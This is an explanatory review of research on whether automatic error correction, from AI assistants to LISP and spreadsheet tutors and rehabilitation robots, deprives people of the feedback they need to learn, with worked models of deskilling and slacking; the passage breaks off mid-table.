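# Does AI error correction deprive people of the feedback they need to improve?

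## How people learn from mistakes, and what correction removes

In AI error correction, software detects and repairs people's mistakes, usually while they work. Examples range from phone autocorrect to systems that rewrite a programmer's code, point out suspicious tissue during a medical examination, or steer a patient's arm in rehabilitation. This usually improves the work. But people learn partly from finding out that they were wrong, so psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether those who get this help end up less skilled when they work without it. The question also matters for human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system, judge its output, and correct or stop it. Someone who has lost the skill to do a job, or never gained it, may struggle to check a machine that does it.

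A bookkeeper wants to calculate the sales tax on a list of prices, and the tax rate is in cell E1. Beside the first price she types =B2*E1, gets the right figure and copies the formula down the column. The spreadsheet shifts cell references as it copies them, so the next row multiplies B3 by E2, which is empty, and that row and every row below it show a tax of zero. Writing the reference as $E$1 keeps it fixed. If an AI assistant adds the dollar signs as she copies, without displaying a message, the column is right, but she never sees the zeros and still thinks that a copied formula keeps pointing at the same cell.

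Designers would call her error a mistake rather than a slip. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) defines a slip as an action the person never intended, and a mistake as a deliberate choice based on a wrong or incomplete understanding of how something works. A person who hits the wrong key already knows better, so a silent correction deprives her of little. Mistakes "can be detected only with feedback", because the action looks right to the person until the consequences show.

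There are still decent reasons to fix errors without pointing them out. The design theorist Don Norman argues that error messages "punish people for not behaving like machines", and that machines should collaborate with people instead of confronting them. Google's PAIR group, which publishes a design guide for AI products, sees more value in errors, saying they can speed up learning by experiment and help users understand the system correctly. Both sources offer design advice, and neither establishes how much a person learns from an error she sees.

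### How an error teaches

Ohlsson (2003), in *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, defines feedback as any information from the environment about whether an action was appropriate, correct or effective. Intrinsic feedback comes from the task itself, like the column of zeros, while extrinsic feedback comes from a teacher, a coach or a tutoring program. An error signal is feedback of either kind that shows a person that what she just did was wrong.

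Ohlsson also has a theory of what the learner does with such a signal, described in EduTech Wiki's *Learning theory of performance errors*. People act on rules of the form "with this goal, in this situation, take this action". A beginner's rules are too general, but she also has expectations about results, for instance that the tax on a positive price should be more than zero. When a result breaks an expectation, she has detected an error. She corrects it by narrowing the rule, so that she copies the formula unchanged if every row has its own tax rate and pins the reference if all the rows share one. Ohlsson and his colleagues built a computer simulation that learned elementary arithmetic and chemistry skills in this way.

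If the theory is roughly right, a silent correction both removes the zeros and puts a correct column in their place. Theories of skill learning commonly assume that success strengthens the rule that came before it, so seeing the correct column may strengthen the bookkeeper's faulty rule. This is an inference, and Ohlsson's simulation could not have tested it because the simulation did not learn from positive feedback.

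The theory also separates knowing how to do a task from knowing what a right result looks like. A learner can know enough about the right result to see that she has made a mistake, but not enough about the task to avoid making it. A supervisor might therefore still recognise bad output after losing the ability to produce good output, but only if she has the right expectation. A bookkeeper who has never met a shifted reference has no particular reason to look for one in a workbook that an AI system built.

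### Silent correction, flagged correction and answer-giving

A silent correction is one made without telling the person she made a mistake, so she gets no feedback on her attempt.

A flagged correction shows the person the repair, or at least marks the error. The assistant might highlight the dollar signs and explain in a line why the reference needs them, or it might only underline the formula and leave the rest to her. The zeros may never appear, but she gets an extrinsic signal in place of the intrinsic one. The extrinsic signal can be better, since a column of zeros might simply baffle her. Ohlsson notes that negative feedback by itself is incomplete information, because the learner still has to work out why the action was wrong and what to do instead.

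Answer-giving supplies the solution before the person has tried anything. A bookkeeper who asks for a tax column gets one with the dollar signs that keep a cell reference fixed when the formula is copied. She has made no error, so she gets no feedback on whether her belief about copied formulas is right.

Laboratory experiments suggest that trying to answer helps people learn, even when they get it wrong. In 2009, Kornell, Hays and Bjork had people learn loosely related word pairs such as "whale–mammal". They showed some pairs whole. For others, they showed only "whale" and asked people to guess the partner before revealing it. The guesses were nearly always wrong, but people later remembered those pairs better. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024), writing in the *British Journal of Educational Psychology*, say that studies usually find that making an error first helps people remember the right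 answer, provided that corrective feedback follows. Guessing and then seeing the right word is like getting a flagged correction, while seeing the whole pair is like being given the answer. Learning word pairs is very different from bookkeeping, and a silent correction omits the feedback that this benefit depends on.

The categories describe what a tool offers, which may differ from what a person does with it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the kind of help a system gives, from finished answers through hints to comments on the person's own attempt, from how the person and the system divide the thinking: who plans, generates, monitors, verifies and corrects. A person can click through hints passively or be prompted by a finished answer to check it carefully. If the bookkeeper accepts a flagged correction without reading it, she learns about as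 much as she would from a silent one.

### Why good work is a poor measure of learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review several decades of experiments that show why one can't judge learning from the work itself. They define learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that survives a delay and carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates for many temporary reasons.

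Practice that improves performance at the time can lead to worse retention later. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over small wooden barriers in a set order. One group did all 18 trials of a movement before starting the next, while another did the same trials in an unpredictable mix. The first group was faster throughout practice, but the mixed group did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. In 2003, Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno found something similar with a list of 40 words. After five minutes, people who had studied the list five times recalled far more than people who had studied it once and then tried four times to recall it. After a week, the self-testers recalled more. Recall was about 75% lower at a week than at five minutes with repeated study, and about 30% lower with self-testing.

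Learners also don't reliably notice which methods help them learn. Kornell and Bjork (2008) taught people to recognise painters' styles by showing them each artist's pictures either grouped together or mixed with other artists' work. People recognised new paintings better after mixing, but when asked after the test, a large majority said grouping had helped them more. A user's sense that she is learning from an AI assistant is therefore weak evidence that she is.

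These experiments varied the order and form of practice, and in none of them did a machine correct people's errors. They show that better performance during practice does not always mean more learning, but not whether this is true under AI correction. The closest comparison in the review is physical guidance, where someone moves the learner's body through the right motion. This reduces errors during practice but often leaves people worse off when they later have to perform alone. Soderstrom and Bjork also warn that difficulty is not good in itself, since it does not help learners who cannot overcome it.

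With AI, the distinction is between assisted performance, how well a person does while the help is available, and unaided performance, how well the same person does once it is gone. Fan proposes measuring learning as the change in unaided performance over a period of use, including on tests given after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. Few data of this kind exist. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but do not measure what people can do alone, and the controlled studies that measure this have had at most about a thousand participants each. Fan draws no conclusion about whether AI helps or harms learning across whole populations, which seems right.

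### Dependence and loss of skill

According to the guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on movement, frequent or immediate feedback improves performance during practice but makes learners dependent on it, so they perform worse when it stops. The hypothesis remains in dispute. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* reports results that support it, while *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports results against it.

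Silent correction gives people too little feedback, while the guidance hypothesis concerns people who get too much. In both cases, people stop catching their own errors, either because they never hear of them or because something else always reports them. An assistant that flags every error restores the feedback that silent correction removes, but it may also teach users to wait for the flag.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, while never-skilling is a beginner's failure to acquire one because a tool did the work. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that experienced doctors are also at risk of never-skilling, because they are beginners again when they face an unfamiliar disease. Greengrass also notes that the two conditions can look identical on a single test taken without the tool. Relearning might distinguish them, since someone who lost a skill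 through disuse should regain it faster than someone who never had it can learn it. There is little evidence on how often AI causes either condition, and Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found that reports from medicine often seem to contradict each other.

### A small model

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the quality of a person's finished work could diverge from their skill.

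Suppose a person errs on a task with probability *e*. A tool silently repairs a share *h* of her errors, and she sees the rest. Each error she sees cuts *e* by a fraction *a*. On an average task, then, *e* falls by the chance of an error, times the chance that she sees it, times the size of the cut: *e* × (1 − *h*) × *ae*, or *a*(1 − *h*)*e*². A drop of that size raises the reciprocal 1/*e* by about *a*(1 − *h*), whatever *e* happens to be. After *n* tasks from a starting rate *e*₀, therefore,

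1/*e* ≈ 1/*e*₀ + *a*(1 − *h*)*n*.

Let her start with errors on 20% of tasks, let each visible error cut the rate by a tenth, and give her 100 tasks.

| Share of errors hidden (*h*) | Errors made | Errors seen | Unaided error rate at the end | Error rate in finished work at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

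The last two columns move in opposite directions. When the tool hides nine errors in ten, her employer sees errors in 1.7% of her work. Without the tool, she errs on 16.7% of tasks, two and a half times the 6.7% rate of someone who practised on 100 tasks without it. She would need 1,000 tasks to reach that rate.

The model leaves out learning from correct examples, although a repaired formula is itself a correct example that anyone can see by clicking on the cell. It also leaves out flagged corrections. If a tool repaired nine errors in ten and showed her every repair, and a flagged error taught as much as one she ran into herself, her unaided error rate would be 6.7% and the error rate in her finished work only 0.7%. Experiments would need to test whether flagged errors do teach as much. The model also assumes that nobody forgets, so *e* never rises. Under that assumption, silent correction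 can slow a beginner's learning, which is a mild form of never-skilling, but it cannot deskill an expert.

The top row also overstates how much feedback the person without a tool gets, because many errors never come to light. A sum that stops one row short, for example, gives a plausible total, with no column of zeros to reveal the mistake. Silent correction removes only the feedback that people would otherwise have received. If nine in ten of this person's errors would have gone unnoticed anyway, the tool cuts the errors in her finished work from 16.7% to 1.7% without reducing what she learns.

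### Four questions to ask of each case

Studies of correction and skill differ a great deal in their tasks and tools, and four questions make them easier to compare.

- Who saw the error? It may have been the person, the software, a teacher or nobody. If there was no attempt, there was no error to see.
- Who repaired it? A person who sees a mark and works out the repair has done something different from one who watches the repair appear, even though both know that they erred.
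- How did the researchers test unaided skill? A quiz minutes after practice says less than a test weeks later on new problems, and a score earned with the tool switched on says nothing about it.
- What did the comparison group do? People who practise alone, with no word on their errors, make almost any tool look instructive. People with a good teacher set a much harder standard.

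## Programming and spreadsheet tutors: when to point out an error

In 1983, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University began building a program that taught LISP, a programming language, and stopped students at their first wrong symbol. They later built versions that marked errors but let students choose when to deal with them, or that reported errors only on request, and compared how well the students could program afterwards. All of these tutors reported errors to students, so the experiments can't show what silent correction does. They do help designers of flagged corrections decide when the flag should appear.

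### How the LISP tutor worked

The tutor was based on a theory called ACT, in which a skill is a large set of if–then rules. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) gives an example from LISP: if the goal is to get the second element of a list, take the first element of its "tail" (everything after the list's first element). With enough rules like this one, the tutor could generate a set of correct solutions to each exercise.

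Each time a student typed a symbol, the tutor checked whether it fitted one of those solutions. If it did, the tutor made no comment. Otherwise, it displayed a message, deleted the symbol and made the student try again. The designers had also written faulty rules that reproduced common errors, so the tutor could often explain what was wrong. If a student made the same type of error three times, or made two errors that the tutor did not recognise, the tutor gave the correct next step with an explanation. Students typically made errors on about 15% of steps.

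In a sample session, a student is told to write a function that lists the whole numbers from 1 to a given number by counting down. She starts her counter at 1, which would be right if she were counting up. The tutor immediately displays a hint that the counter can't start from a constant, so she never sees what her plan would have produced. At the next step she types "lop", and the tutor only suggests "loop", which is about all the feedback a slip like this needs.

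The tutor also supplied small parts of the answer. It typed the closing brackets and laid out the empty slots of each command, so students had no chance to get these wrong. Students finished the course able to program, but they had some difficulty with LISP's syntax when they worked without the tutor's editor. According to Anderson and colleagues, this was because the students had never acquired the necessary rules. This was a mild case of never-skilling, since students seem to have picked up the syntax later without much trouble.

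The designers had a theoretical reason for interrupting so early. In the ACT theory of the early 1980s, a learner builds a new rule from the record of what she has just done, and all the relevant parts must be in her mind at once. If she hears about an error ten steps late, she has to connect the correction with a choice she made much earlier. By 1995 the theory held instead that people learn by studying the finished solution, so it no longer mattered whether the critical steps came close together. Anderson and colleagues concede that this change removed the main theoretical justification for immediate feedback. They kept two practical ones: students spend less time pursuing errors, and the program can interpret their work more easily.

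### Four versions of one tutor

Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, put the theory to the test with four versions of the tutor:

- Immediate correction: the standard tutor, which interrupted at each error and made the student fix it.
- Flagged errors: the tutor displayed a wrong symbol in bold, and the student could fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on.
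- Feedback on demand: the tutor reported nothing until the student asked it to check her code, and then explained the first error it found.
- No tutor: the student got no advice.

In all four versions, students could run their code and see whether it worked, so even those without a tutor had intrinsic feedback. This makes them a fairer comparison group than people who get no feedback.

Fifty-five students took two introductory lessons with one of the versions and then sat a paper test. The immediate-correction group averaged 55%, and the other groups averaged between 70% and 75%. But absences had left the groups poorly matched, and the differences were not statistically significant, with or without an adjustment for ability. The groups spent about the same time on the exercises.

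Differences appeared in a longer experiment summarised by Anderson and colleagues. It covered five lessons, ending with recursion (functions that call themselves), which beginners find hard. Students then took two tests without the tutor, one on paper and one in an ordinary LISP environment. Average scores were 55% after immediate correction, 55% after flagged errors and 58% after feedback on demand, against 43% for students who had no tutor. Students with immediate correction were the fastest, followed by those with flagged errors and then those with feedback on demand. Students without a tutor took about three times as long as those with immediate correction. In 2001, Corbett and Anderson also reported that immediate correction saved time and that the three tutored groups did equally well on tests.

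The untutored group's low score is weaker evidence for error feedback than it seems. Those students failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, while everyone with a tutor eventually solved them all. Anderson and colleagues think that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood, and that the untutored students might have caught up if they had been given enough time. If so, the tutor helped by getting students unstuck, and the timing of that help made little difference.

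Students made little use of the control they had. In the five-lesson experiment, those who saw an error flagged in bold fixed it at once 80% of the time, although they could have left it. In 90% of the exercises, those who had to ask for feedback waited until they had a complete draft. In the two-lesson experiment, only three of the eleven students who had to ask for feedback ever asked the tutor to check their code. A tool that checks work only on request may therefore go largely unused, even by students with a test ahead of them.

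The versions also affected how well students judged their own learning. In the two-lesson experiment, groups that received more help found the exercises harder. Students without a tutor found them easiest and gave the highest ratings of how well they had learned the material, 5.8 out of 7, but their ratings were not reliably related to their test scores. Among students with immediate correction, those who thought they had learned more tended to score higher. Corbett and Anderson conclude that students who received more assistance estimated their mastery more accurately. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive, but hearing about errors may help people recognize when to distrust themselves, a benefit that a skill test doesn't measure.

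Explaining errors helped LISP students during practice but did not raise their test scores. Anderson and colleagues compared students who read an explanation of each error with students who were only told that they were wrong. Those who read explanations made fewer errors during practice (15% against 22%) and fixed more of them at the first attempt (65% against 38%). But the two groups scored 90% and 91% on a quiz straight afterwards, and on the final exam the students without explanations scored 80% against 76%, which was not a significant difference. In a similar experiment with a geometry tutor, Jean McKendree also found no lasting benefit until she rewrote the messages to fit each problem closely. Students who read the new messages did better on the final test as well. Her students worked through a fixed set of problems, while the LISP students had enough practice to reach a high standard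 with or without explanations, so good explanations may matter most when practice is short.

### The case for waiting

The tests in these experiments measured the share of correct answers. They did not record how many mistakes a student made while working toward an answer, or whether the student noticed them without help. Schooler and Anderson (1990) measured both in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*.

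People at Carnegie Mellon who had never used LISP learned seven of its functions. On the first day, the tutor told half of them about an error as soon as they chose a wrong function, and the other half only after they had completed the whole expression. On the second day, everyone solved new problems without feedback from the tutor, though they still had LISP's own cryptic error messages and could see what their finished code returned.

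In the first experiment, which had seven to nine people in each of four groups, immediate feedback cut training time by 40%, and the learners who received it did no worse the next day than those whose feedback was delayed. Schooler and Anderson suspected that the software had handicapped the delayed group. To replace a function, a learner had to delete it together with everything inside it and type the contents again. Feedback also appeared automatically once an expression was complete, so learners had no time to look over what they had written. The delayed group caught only 7% of their own errors before the tutor reported them.

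The second experiment, with 32 people, fixed both problems. Learners could replace a single function, and the tutor waited until they pressed a key to submit their answer. The delayed group now caught 37% of their errors during training. The immediate group still finished training sooner, in 1,390 seconds against 1,699, but the difference was not significant. On the next day's test, the immediate group averaged 45.3 errors and took 1,727 seconds, while the delayed group averaged 22.0 errors and took 1,156 seconds.

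A third experiment, again with 32 people, tested whether the editor explained why the first two had different results. Learners trained with immediate feedback or one of the two delayed versions, then took the test under the conditions of either the first or the second experiment. The delayed groups did better under both, so the first experiment's result did not replicate, even with the same clumsy editor.

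| Experiment | Test errors after immediate feedback | Test errors after delayed feedback | Own errors caught on the test, immediate | Own errors caught on the test, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 13% | 17% |
| 2 | 45.3 | 22.0 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 34 | 18 | 14% | 34% |

The samples are too small to give much confidence in the size of these effects. The third experiment had only four people in each of the eight combinations of training and test. The overall difference in errors and the difference in self-correction were significant in that experiment, but the difference in test time was not. In the second experiment, the gap in self-correction could easily be due to chance.

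The test also resembled the delayed group's training more than the immediate group's. People trained with immediate feedback had never needed to go back through an expression and repair it, so they may simply have been clumsy with the editor. Schooler and Anderson tried to rule this out by looking only at the first step of each solution, where skill with the editor should hardly matter. The delayed group took longer over that step (425 seconds in total against 345) and made fewer errors (4.3 against 6.3), although the difference in errors was not significant. This fits the idea that the delayed group had learned to plan before typing.

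Schooler and Anderson offer two explanations for the benefit of delay. One is that an interruption pushes the learner's own plan out of working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. Their example is a learner called RM, who wanted the second element of the list (q a r s). The right expression is (head (tail y)), where y is the list, "tail" drops the first element and "head" takes the first of what remains. LISP evaluates expressions from the inside out, so a programmer has to type the last operation first. RM had the right plan but typed "tail" first, and the tutor responded that it expected "head". He typed "head" without knowing why. By the time he needed "tail", he had forgotten it was part of his plan. When the tutor suggested it, he typed that too, saying that he did not know where the computer was going. He studied the expression and saw why it worked only when it was nearly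 complete, and then solved several similar problems without error. He could have finished the exercise without stopping to think, just by typing what the tutor suggested.

The other explanation is the guidance hypothesis, which says that a learner who is always told about errors immediately gets no practice in finding them herself. That skill matters mainly once the tutor is gone. Learners also need it to check somebody else's code, although none of these experiments tested that.

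These results are hard to reconcile with the five-lesson experiment. Students in that experiment who got feedback on demand nearly always waited until they had a complete draft, so their feedback was delayed too, yet they scored about the same as students whom the tutor interrupted. The different measures may explain part of the difference. A student who makes four errors and fixes them all gets full marks on a test of finished programs, but does poorly when researchers count errors and measure time. Chance may also have played a part, because few people took part in the experiments. John Anderson, who worked on both sets of experiments, still favoured immediate feedback with short messages in 1995.

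### What delay means in a classroom and in a laboratory

Larger reviews give more support to immediate feedback than to delayed feedback. In 1988, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik combined 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning. Immediate feedback usually worked better when students took classroom quizzes on course material, while delayed feedback usually worked better when volunteers in a laboratory learned the answers to a set of test questions. Kulik and Kulik concluded that delay helps only in special experimental situations and otherwise tends to hinder learning. In 2015, Fabienne van der Kleij, Remco Feskens and Theo Eggen combined 40 studies of feedback given by computers and also found smaller benefits when the feedback came late.

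The design of the laboratory experiments explains much of the disagreement. *Learning From Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010) describes a typical design in which people study some facts or a short text and take a first test. They see the correct answers either immediately or after a delay filled with another task, and take a final test some time later. Delayed feedback therefore also serves as a second study session. Memory research has long found that people remember material better when they study it on separate occasions, so the delayed group may benefit from the spacing rather than from having been left in error. If everyone takes the final test at the same time, the delayed group has also seen the answers more recently.

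In a laboratory, the experimenter makes sure that people read delayed feedback, but a student who gets a quiz back a week later may just look at the mark and put the paper away. The delay then also reduces how much feedback she takes in.

Neither setting is much like programming. An error in one line of code can break all the code that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question does not affect the next question. In the experiments on facts, the correct answers sometimes came a day or two later, while Schooler and Anderson's learners usually had to wait only until they finished an expression. A programmer who works uncorrected for a few minutes has time to notice an odd result and look for its cause, but someone who has answered a trivia question wrongly has nothing to inspect, however long the delay.

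### Letting a reasonable error stand

In 2005, Mathan and Koedinger argued that researchers should be asking what model of desired performance a tutor compares students' work with, rather than when it should give feedback. They agreed with advocates of delayed feedback that students should practise looking for errors and learning from them, but saw no need to delay feedback to achieve this. The LISP tutor's model was an expert who makes no errors, so any error was a reason to interrupt. Mathan and Koedinger proposed a model of an "intelligent novice" instead, who makes reasonable errors but checks her work, notices that something is wrong and repairs it. A tutor based on this model lets certain errors pass and steps in when the student fails to deal with them.

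They compared the two models by giving one group of students a spreadsheet-formula tutor with the expert model and the other group a tutor with the intelligent-novice model. The tutors covered the same problem that the bookkeeper had in the last section, so her error illustrates the difference, although the details below are invented.

A student types `=B2*E1` to multiply the first price by the tax rate, and the result is correct. The expert tutor interrupts immediately, explains that the reference to E1 will change when she copies the formula, and asks her to fix it. She types `=B2*$E$1`, copies it down and gets a correct column. She never sees the errors that copying her original formula would have produced.

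The intelligent-novice tutor accepts the first formula and lets her copy it, which produces the zeros. If she notices them and adds the dollar signs, the tutor does not interrupt. If she tries to move on to the next problem, it stops her and asks her to find a cell with a wrong value. She clicks on the second row and reads `=B3*E2`. The tutor asks which part of the formula should have stayed the same, and she corrects the original and copies it again. She has now seen how copying changes a reference and practised tracing a strange result to its cause.

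Mathan and Koedinger found that students who used the intelligent-novice tutor understood the principles better, applied their skills better to new problems and remembered more over time. This fits a finding by Metcalfe and colleagues, who compared ways of teaching students who had made errors. Students learned more from discussing the errors and the reasons for them than from working towards the correct solution, whether through a lecture or a class discussion.

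The spreadsheet experiment compared two ways of flagging errors, so no student worked unaided or with silent correction. Unlike the old tutor, the new one let errors stand and guided students through finding and repairing them. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed, but the LISP experiments suggest that the guidance was important. Students with feedback on demand could also let their errors stand, yet they scored no higher than the rest. When they asked for feedback, the tutor identified the first error, so they didn't have to find it themselves.

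The method depends on errors that have visible consequences, like the column of zeros. If the bookkeeper's formula for a total left out the last row, she could stare at the result for a long time without learning anything. A tutor could still let that error stand for a while, but it would have to teach her a check, such as adding up a few rows by hand. Letting errors stand also requires a place where they do no harm, and a practice spreadsheet is safer than a client's accounts.

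### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the general problem of how a learning environment should balance giving information or help against withholding it. Help saves time and keeps people from floundering, but it can leave them with little to work out for themselves. Withholding help makes them do that work, but they may fail at it, give up or practise the wrong thing. Koedinger and Aleven did not offer a formula for this balance. The dilemma is at least as serious for tutors built on language models, which can produce a complete solution whenever a student asks.

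In Schooler and Anderson's second experiment, programmers given immediate feedback finished training 309 seconds sooner on average but then took 571 seconds longer on the test. The delayed group therefore more than made up its extra training time within a single set of problems. But learners with immediate feedback could have used the 309 seconds to practise on about a fifth more problems, and nobody tested whether that would have helped. In the five-lesson experiment, immediate correction saved time without worsening test performance. An instructor with a fixed number of hours and a long syllabus would have good reason to prefer it.

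The right balance probably also differs between students. In their two-lesson experiment, Corbett and Anderson measured each student's ability by results in the rest of the course, and compared it with the student's score on the first test. Scores rose almost twice as steeply with ability without a tutor as with immediate correction. Weaker students seem to have relied on the tutor more, and so to have lost more without it.

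A tutor can try to allow for such differences. The LISP tutor kept estimating the probability that a student had learned each rule, and gave her more exercises until the estimates were high enough. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) describes later tutors that choose each new problem in the same way, and lists guidance on individual steps among the reasons that such tutors work. A tutor could also use these estimates to decide when to interrupt. It might correct a beginner at once, but let a student who has nearly mastered a rule find the error herself.

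## Training robots that correct a person's movement

Rehabilitation robots correct errors by force. A patient walks on a treadmill with one leg strapped to a motorised frame, and when the leg strays from a normal step, the motors push it back. Unlike the programming tutors, which told students about errors they had already made, a robot can prevent an error. The patient may feel the push, but she doesn't find out where her own muscles would have taken the leg.

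Psychologists first studied dependence on help with something much gentler than a robot: telling people how far off they had been.

### Feedback after every attempt

Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) had people practise a timed movement and varied how long they waited to see their results. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Seventy-two students pushed a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 1,000 milliseconds. An experimenter plotted each time on a graph, which one group saw after every attempt and the other groups saw after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so everyone eventually got the same information.

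Over 140 practice attempts, the group with immediate results did best. Their average times were off target by 22 milliseconds, against 32, 48 and 52 for the groups that waited longer. Ten minutes later, on a test without feedback, the groups did about equally well. After two days the order had reversed, and the longer people had waited for results in practice, the smaller their errors were. The group averages ranged from about 26 to 51 milliseconds. (One sentence in the 1988 report attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, contradicting the report's own discussion and the 1989 abstract.)

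The groups differed mainly in how far their average time had moved from the 1,000-millisecond target, and little in how consistent they were. During the two-day test, people who had seen every result immediately tended to drift further from the target, while those who had waited for 15 attempts tended to get closer. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that people who have to wait learn to judge a movement by how it felt, and can still do so when nobody reports the result. The US Army paid for the research with marksmanship in mind, since a soldier who sees every hit on the range may not see them through smoke and dust.

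Attempts to train this judgement directly have had mixed results. In 1978, Hogan and Yanowitz found that people who guessed their own times before hearing them kept up their performance when the feedback stopped, but unlike the comparison group, they also went on guessing during the test. Schmidt's laboratory removed that difference in a larger experiment and found no significant benefit ten minutes after practice.

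Results were also mixed when researchers gave feedback less often instead of delaying it. In 1990, Carolee Winstein and Schmidt reported that people retained a movement better after feedback on half of their attempts than after feedback on all of them. But Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list that paper's first experiment among those that did not show a disadvantage of feedback on every attempt. Schmidt and Shapiro had also compared feedback on every attempt with feedback on every third one, and found no significant difference after two days.

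### How well the guidance hypothesis has held up

These experiments became the main support for the guidance hypothesis, that frequent feedback creates dependence. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* combined 37 studies with 1,145 participants under a preregistered plan. People who had practised with less feedback did 0.06 standard deviations better on tests soon after practice and 0.21 better on delayed tests. An advantage of 0.21 is small, meaning that about 58% of the people with less feedback would beat the average of those with full feedback. The hypothesis predicts that the advantage grows once the temporary effects of practice wear off, but the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked some of the necessary data.

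The average may also hide real differences between tasks. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998), frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, 20 volunteers used sounds to learn an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of the arm, and more feedback again worked better. Frequent feedback may help more on these tasks because a beginner has much more to find out than someone pushing a slide, who has only one number to get right and may soon be able to feel it. Researchers have not settled the question.

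*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of the attempts at a balance task. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement, so the least feedback is not always best.

Recent trials often find that gains made with feedback disappear without it, but not that the feedback does harm. In *Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning* (2025), people learned a sequence of finger movements better when each movement produced a matching musical pitch. On a later test without the pitches, they did no better or worse than people who had trained with fixed or random ones. *Real-time visual feedback on dynamic postural stability modulates performance and strategy* (October 2026) tested several kinds of live feedback on balance. Only feedback on how fast the trunk was rotating left any improvement five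 minutes later. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning* (April 2026) supports the hypothesis more, reporting a benefit from limiting feedback to about two attempts in ten.

There is therefore good evidence that people's performance with feedback overstates what they can do without it. The evidence that frequent feedback leaves people less skilled than occasional feedback is much weaker and depends on the task.

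### When the machine does the moving

People may come to depend more on physical guidance than on information about their performance. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (1994), people practised moving to a target. Some had physical guidance and others were told how accurate they had been. Each kind of help was either frequent or gradually withdrawn. People who had frequent physical guidance retained the movement worst.

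*The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning* (Garzás-Villar, Boersma and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller disadvantage with a modern robot. Forty healthy people used a robot's handle to swing a virtual pendulum at a series of targets. For half of them, the robot pushed the handle along the best path during training. The researchers switched this guidance off in some rounds so that people would not come to rely on it. On a test later the same day, errors had fallen by an estimated 28% in the guided group and 38% in the unguided group, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). One to three days later, the figures were 31.5% and 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guidance may have done some harm, and there was no sign that it helped.

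One reason physical help might hold people back is slacking. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* describes patients who learn to supply just enough force to complete the task while the machine does most of the work. They need not be lazy or even aware of it. People generally learn to move with less effort as they practice, and if a robot corrects their errors, they can save effort by pushing less. Slacking differs from a lack of information, because a patient might know that her leg is off course and still leave the robot to correct it.

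### A model of slacking

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how quickly a robot must withdraw its help to prevent this. Ten healthy people walked on a treadmill with a small robot attached to one leg. As the leg swung forward, the robot pushed it upwards with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, which made them step too high. The push simulated an injury, and within tens of steps people learned to press down against it. The robot could also help them by cancelling part of its own push.

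In the model, the force with which a learner presses down depends on her last force and her last error:

next force = *f* × last force + *g* × last error

The forgetting factor *f* is the share of her force that the learner carries over to the next step, and *g* is the force she adds for each centimetre of error. In earlier tests, *f* averaged 0.76 and *g* averaged 0.80 newtons per centimetre. A learner who made no error would therefore reduce her force by 24% with each step, which is how the model represents slacking. In the model, her leg behaves like a spring that rises one centimetre for every 3 newtons of net upward force.

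Suppose the push is a constant 12 newtons (an invented figure). Her first step is 12 ÷ 3 = 4 cm too high. On the second, she presses down with 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 newtons, and the error falls to 2.9 cm. On the third, she keeps 2.43 of those newtons and adds 2.35 in response to the new error, which falls to 2.4 cm. She eventually settles at 6.3 newtons and an error of 1.9 cm, where she loses as much force with each step as the error adds.

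The robot follows a rule of the same form, with its own forgetting factor. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes similar rules in other machines, including MIT-MANUS, a robot for arm training. The table compares a robot that keeps 40% of its help from one step to the next with one that keeps 90%. In both cases, the robot starts with 6 newtons of help and adds 0.80 newtons per centimetre of error, close to the value in the experiment. Forces are in newtons and errors in centimetres.

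| Step | Learner's force (40% robot) | Robot's help (40%) | Error (40%) | Learner's force (90% robot) | Robot's help (90%) | Error (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Eventually | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 0.8 |

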